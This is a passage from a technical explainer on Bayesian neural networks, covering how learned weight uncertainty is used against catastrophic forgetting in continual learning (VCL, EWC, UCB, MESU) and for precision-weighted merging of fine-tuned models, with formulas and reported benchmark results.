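The first is continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. Ordinary training tends to overwrite weights that are important for the earlier tasks, so accuracy on those tasks drops sharply, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If every weight has a learned σ, one possible remedy is to hold the weights with small σ in place and let the others change.

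The second use is merging networks that were trained separately. If a weight has different values in two networks, the merged value can lie closer to the one with the smaller σ.

Both uses have a cheaper rival. Since σ mostly reflects curvature, one could train an ordinary network and estimate the curvature afterwards.

### The old posterior as the new prior

For two datasets D₁ and D₂, Bayes' rule gives

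P(w|D₁,D₂) ∝ P(D₂|w) P(w|D₁)

The posterior from the first task takes the place of the prior for the second, and nobody needs D₁ again. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, applied this rule with a mean-field Gaussian q in place of the exact posterior. For each new task, their method (VCL) minimises

KL(q_new‖q_old) − E[log P(D_new|w)]

where the average is over q_new. This is the objective of Bayes by Backprop with q_old as the prior. The KL term has the same formula as before, except that the part that pulled each mean towards zero now pulls it towards its old value:

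(μ_new − μ_old)²/(2σ_old²)

This penalty makes weights with a small σ_old harder to change. Moving a mean by 0.1 adds 50 nats if σ_old is 0.01, but only 0.02 nats if σ_old is 0.5. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (2019) calls such methods "prior-focused".

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an earlier method, adds a very similar penalty to ordinary training:

½ c F (w_new − w_old)²

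Here F is the sum of the squared gradients for a weight, calculated after the old task, and c is a strength the researcher chooses. F, like 1/σ², reflects the curvature, so with c = 1 the two penalties are nearly the same whenever the data outweigh the prior. VCL has no c to tune because σ_old sets the strength, so the absolute size of σ matters. Training at a temperature of 0.1 would make σ about a third as large and the penalty ten times larger.

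Neither penalty accounts for correlations between weights. In the earlier example of two weights on equal inputs, each σ is 0.1 and the predictions depend only on the sum of the weights. Raising one weight by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 leaves every old prediction unchanged, yet the mean-field penalty is 25 nats, compared with 0.25 under the exact posterior. Raising both weights by 0.5 changes the predictions a lot, but the mean-field penalty is still 25 nats, about half the exact value.

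The penalty can also protect a weight that stores nothing useful. The output weight of the switched-off unit described earlier has μ = 0 and σ = 0.01. A later task could need that unit, but moving the weight to 0.5 would add a penalty of 1,250 nats, so the network may never use the unit again.

### Results on digits and letters

Nguyen and colleagues tested VCL on three sequences of tasks. In Permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of every digit image in its own fixed way. In Split MNIST, the network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. Split notMNIST does the same with pairs of letters in many fonts. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training:

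| Method | Permuted MNIST (10 tasks) | Split MNIST (5 tasks) | Split notMNIST (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | 90% | 97.0% | 92% |
| VCL with stored examples | 93% | 98.4% | 96% |
| EWC | 84% | 63.1% | 71% |
| Diagonal Laplace | 82% | 61.2% | 63% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 86% | 98.9% | 94% |

Synaptic Intelligence scores each weight by how much its changes contributed to the loss during training. Diagonal Laplace adds up the curvature from each task, measured at the trained weights, so it is the closest method to VCL that doesn't learn σ. VCL beat Diagonal Laplace by 8 points on Permuted MNIST and by 36 on Split MNIST, even though the researchers tuned the penalty strength for the rival methods and not for VCL.

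The large gap on Split MNIST depends heavily on how the baselines were run. In *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019) measured an accuracy of 95.8% for EWC and 98.2% for VCL on the same five tasks. An ordinary network with no protection averaged 90.6%, and one whose shared layers they froze after the first task reached 98.5%, slightly more than VCL. Because freezing the shared layers works this well, Split MNIST is a poor test of how well a method chooses which weights to protect.

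Split MNIST is easy partly because each task has its own output layer, or head, and the program knows which head to use for each test image. The network never has to decide between a 1 and a 7, only between a 0 and a 1. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, found that VCL with a single shared head hardly improved on ordinary training. They then ran a harder version in which the network had to choose among all ten classes, using digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images:

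| Method | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| VCL | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| VCL with 200 stored examples per task | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| ProtoCL with 200 stored examples per task | 93.7% | 82.7% |

A network that classified only the last pair of classes correctly would score 20%. ProtoCL, the paper's own method, gives each class a Gaussian in the network's feature space and has no distribution over the network's weights. Its stored examples help keep the old classes apart as the features change.

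VCL can also use stored examples. It holds some examples from each task out of the main updates and trains on them just before making predictions. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* describes these examples as essential to VCL's performance. On Permuted MNIST, storing 5,000 examples per task raised VCL's accuracy from 90% to 95.5%. According to Kessler and colleagues, Bayesian methods that restrain the weights have not performed as well on image benchmarks as methods that replay old examples.

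### A richer posterior did not prevent forgetting

With the exact posterior, learning in steps would give the same result as learning everything at once, so the mean-field approximation is an obvious possible cause when VCL forgets. Kessler and colleagues tested this explanation on five simple two-class problems with two inputs each, using a network with 10 hidden units. They drew weights from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, and used that mixture as the prior for the next task.

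This network was 100% accurate when it learned all five problems together. When it learned them in sequence, it forgot the earlier ones and did not do noticeably better than VCL with a shared head. VCL with separate heads clearly outperformed it, so the separate heads, not the posterior, were retaining the knowledge.

The experiment shows that a much richer approximation than a mean-field Gaussian was still not good enough, even for a tiny network. It does not prove that exact inference would fail. Samples from the fitted mixture were as accurate on the current task as the original samples, but the mixture gave too little probability to weights needed for the next task.

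Even with exact inference, a model can forget if it cannot represent all the tasks. Suppose a model has one weight, which predicts the average of the data, and the noise variance is 1. After 110 observations around −1, the weight has a mean close to −1 and σ ≈ 0.095. This small σ protects the weight only against weaker evidence, so another 110 observations around 1 move the mean to about 0, more than ten of the old standard deviations away, and the prediction is wrong for both tasks. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, the mean ends at about 0.82, much closer to the average of the second task.

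### Scaling the learning rate by σ

In uncertainty-guided continual learning with Bayesian neural networks (UCB), Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks with Bayes by Backprop and, after each task, multiplied the learning rate of every mean by its σ. For the same gradient, a weight with σ = 0.5 then takes steps 50 times as large as one with σ = 0.01.

UCB keeps the original prior and doesn't store the old means, so nothing pulls a precise weight back to its old value. The weight can still drift a long way if the new task keeps pushing it in one direction.

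A variant called UCB-P ranks each layer's weights by signal-to-noise ratio after every task. It freezes the highest-ranked weights, sets the rest to zero, and trains only the zeroed weights on later tasks. Because the frozen weights don't change, old tasks lose accuracy only from the pruning. UCB-P also saves a mask of the weights each task uses, and it needs each test image's task label to select the right mask.

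The comparison below includes a sequence that alternates between parts of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a sequence of eight whole datasets, among them faces, traffic signs and clothing. All the methods had separate heads:

| Method | Split MNIST | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, no protection | 93.4% | 68.9% | 43.1% |
| EWC | 95.8% | 72.5% | 50.7% |
| HAT | 99.6% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
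| UCB-P | 99.3% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| UCB | 99.6% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Bayes by Backprop, all tasks together | 99.9% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

On the eight datasets, UCB almost matched a network trained on all eight together. HAT, which learns a nearly binary mask over the hidden units for each task and has no σ, came within 2.4 points of UCB.

UCB's 33-point lead over EWC on that sequence doesn't isolate the effect of using σ instead of a curvature estimate, because UCB changes learning rates while EWC adds a penalty. Scaling an ordinary network's learning rates by 1/√F would be a fairer test. The lead may also have a simpler explanation, since multiplying learning rates by σ slows down every weight whose σ is below 1, and slower training alone reduces forgetting. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared several versions of their rule, but none slowed all the weights equally, so they did not rule this out.

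Those versions differed little in accuracy. With MNIST split into two tasks, scaling by σ gave 99.2% and scaling by the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio gave 98.4%. For UCB-P, ranking by the ratio gave 99.0% and ranking by 1/σ gave 98.9%. PackNet, which freezes weights according to their magnitude, also showed no forgetting on this test, and UCB was only slightly more accurate.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested UCB without separate heads. On the eight datasets, with one output layer for all 293 classes and no information about the task, it scored 76.8%, compared with 47.6% for the unprotected network. This is better evidence than the MNIST version of the test, in which the unprotected network scored 98.1% and there was hardly any forgetting to prevent.

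### Forgetting on purpose

If every posterior becomes the next prior, precision only accumulates. After enough tasks, all the σ values are tiny and the network can no longer learn. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, discuss this problem under the name "catastrophic remembering". Their method, called MESU, approximates a posterior based only on the last N minibatches. At each step, it changes the mean and standard deviation of a weight by

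Δμ = −σ² ∂C/∂μ + σ²(μp − μ)/(Nσp²)

Δσ = −½σ² ∂C/∂σ + σ(σp² − σ²)/(2Nσp²)

C is the expected loss on the current minibatch, and μp and σp are the mean and standard deviation of the original prior. The first part of each update fits the weight to new data, with σ² as the learning rate, and the second part slowly pulls the weight back toward the prior. If the data stay the same, σ² settles at 1/(NH + 1/σp²), where H is the curvature from one minibatch, which is the usual formula for a dataset of N minibatches.

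For a weight with H = 1 and σp = 1, σ settles at about 0.01 when N = 10,000. Without forgetting, σ would be about 0.001 after a million minibatches, and the weight would learn 100 times more slowly.

Bonnet and colleagues trained small networks with 50 hidden units on 200 successive Permuted MNIST tasks, with a window of about five tasks. On the tasks in that window, MESU was 91.3% accurate, against 88.5% for a version of EWC with running estimates and 87.0% for Synaptic Intelligence. FOO-VB, a diagonal Bayesian method without forgetting, fell below 70% on the five most recent tasks.

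However, FOO-VB had the higher average over all 200 tasks. Scoring only the last five tasks favours a method designed to remember five. A small network cannot retain 200 tasks, so a researcher has to choose N according to whether old or new tasks matter more. Wider networks did best with windows of 20 tasks or more.

MESU also does not need to know when one task ends and another begins. Bonnet and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a separate head for each task, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100. MESU had the highest average accuracy and beat EWC and Synaptic Intelligence on all but three of the 11 tasks. When they cut each task into 16 pieces and interleaved the pieces, EWC and Synaptic Intelligence got much worse, because both calculate importance at the end of a task. MESU stayed ahead of Adam by 2 to 17 points. In this setting, updating σ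 continuously during training has a practical advantage over estimating curvature afterwards, even though Bonnet and colleagues confirmed that σ² closely follows the inverse of the curvature.

Forgetting also preserves the uncertainty in the predictions. FOO-VB treats each pass through the data as new evidence, so after 1,000 passes through MNIST its σ values had collapsed and it could no longer tell unfamiliar images from digits. MESU still separated them almost perfectly. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies forgetting to weights that can only be −1 or 1, where the return to the prior stops the probability of either value from reaching 0 or 1.

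MESU's derivation assumes that all tasks constrain the weights equally, which Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. Sampling the weights also takes a lot of computation in very large networks.

### Averaging weights by precision

Suppose two networks with the same architecture have learned from different data, and their posteriors for one weight are Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, we can combine the evidence by multiplying the densities. The negative logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant,

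(w − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) + (w − μ₂)²/(2σ₂²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the merged mean:

μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The merged mean is the average of the two means weighted by their precisions (1/σ²), and the merged precision is the sum of the two precisions. If a weight has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1 in one network and μ = 0 and σ = 0.5 in the other, the precisions are 100 and 4. The merged mean is 100/104 ≈ 0.96, whereas a plain average would be 0.5.

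Multiplying the posteriors counts the prior twice, because each posterior already includes it. Dividing the product by the prior corrects the error. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the merged precision falls to 103 and the mean rises to 0.971. The correction matters more if the prior is narrow. If σp = 0.5, the second network's posterior equals the prior, so that network has learned nothing about the weight, and the corrected mean is exactly 1.0.

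The error grows with the number of networks. In federated learning, several sites, such as hospitals, train on their own data and share only the weights. If ten sites have learned nothing about a weight and σp = 1, the uncorrected product has σ ≈ 0.32, as if the data had narrowed it. Precision weighting can combine the networks in any order, but VCL must take datasets strictly in sequence, which *Distributed Weight Consolidation* (2018), a case study in segmenting brain images, notes is a limitation for this kind of distributed training.

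Averaging also assumes that a given weight has the same function in every network. This assumption usually fails for networks trained from different random initializations, because their hidden units are in different orders. Most merging experiments avoid the problem by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model.

### Merging fine-tuned language models

For fine-tuned copies, the pretrained model plays the part of the prior. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, reached a merging formula from another direction. They asked how far a merged model is from one trained on all the datasets together. The distance depends on how much the gradient of each model's loss changes between that model's own weights and the jointly trained ones. Approximating this change by curvature times distance gives, for each weight,

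w = w₀ + Σ [(H₀ + Hₜ)/(H₀ + ΣHₜ)] (wₜ − w₀)

Here w₀ is the pretrained value, H₀ is its precision, and Hₜ is the curvature that dataset t adds. The formula is the precision-weighted average with the prior counted once. The full version also lets each dataset have its own importance.

It also exposes what simpler methods assume. Task arithmetic, a popular method, adds up the changes from all the fine-tuned models, usually after multiplying them by a tuned factor. The table compares the rules for a weight with w₀ = 0 and H₀ = 1, using a factor of 1 for task arithmetic:

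| Rule | One model at 1.0 (precision 100), one at 0 (precision 4) | Both models at 1.0 (precision 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Precision-weighted, prior counted twice | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Precision-weighted, prior counted once | 0.97 | 1.005 |

In the second case, task arithmetic goes far past the value both models agree on. The last rule goes very slightly past it because the prior pulled each model towards zero, and that pull should count only once.

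Daheim and colleagues report that their method consistently improves on the simpler schemes for language models and vision transformers, and is less sensitive to the tuned factors. The method can use squared gradients calculated after ordinary training, so these gains support weighting by curvature but don't require a learned σ.

Shen and colleagues compared the two sources of curvature by repeating the merging experiment with RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, fine-tuned separately on five sets of reviews. Merging with the curvature that IVON had learned during training gave an average accuracy of 94.0%, and merging with squared gradients gave 93.9%, a difference too small to favour either. IVON was more convenient, because the squared gradients took an extra pass through all the data. However, IVON supplied only the Hₜ values. H₀ still came from squared gradients, because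 IVON had not been used for pretraining. The comparison also lacks a plain average, so it does not show how much either kind of weighting helped.

Even the saving in computation may not require IVON. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) reused the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps for each weight. This estimate is cruder because it includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights had other values, and because it squares minibatch gradients, which had worked worst for training in Shen and colleagues' comparison of curvature estimates. In merging, however, an error that scales every estimate by the same factor cancels out, because only the relative sizes matter.

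Li and colleagues tested Adam's running average of squared gradients in six settings, including merging. It performed about as well as squared gradients calculated separately for each example after training, and in all six settings it beat a baseline that used no curvature estimate. Anyone who has saved this average from an ordinary training run can therefore use it to weight a merge without training a variational network or going back to the data.
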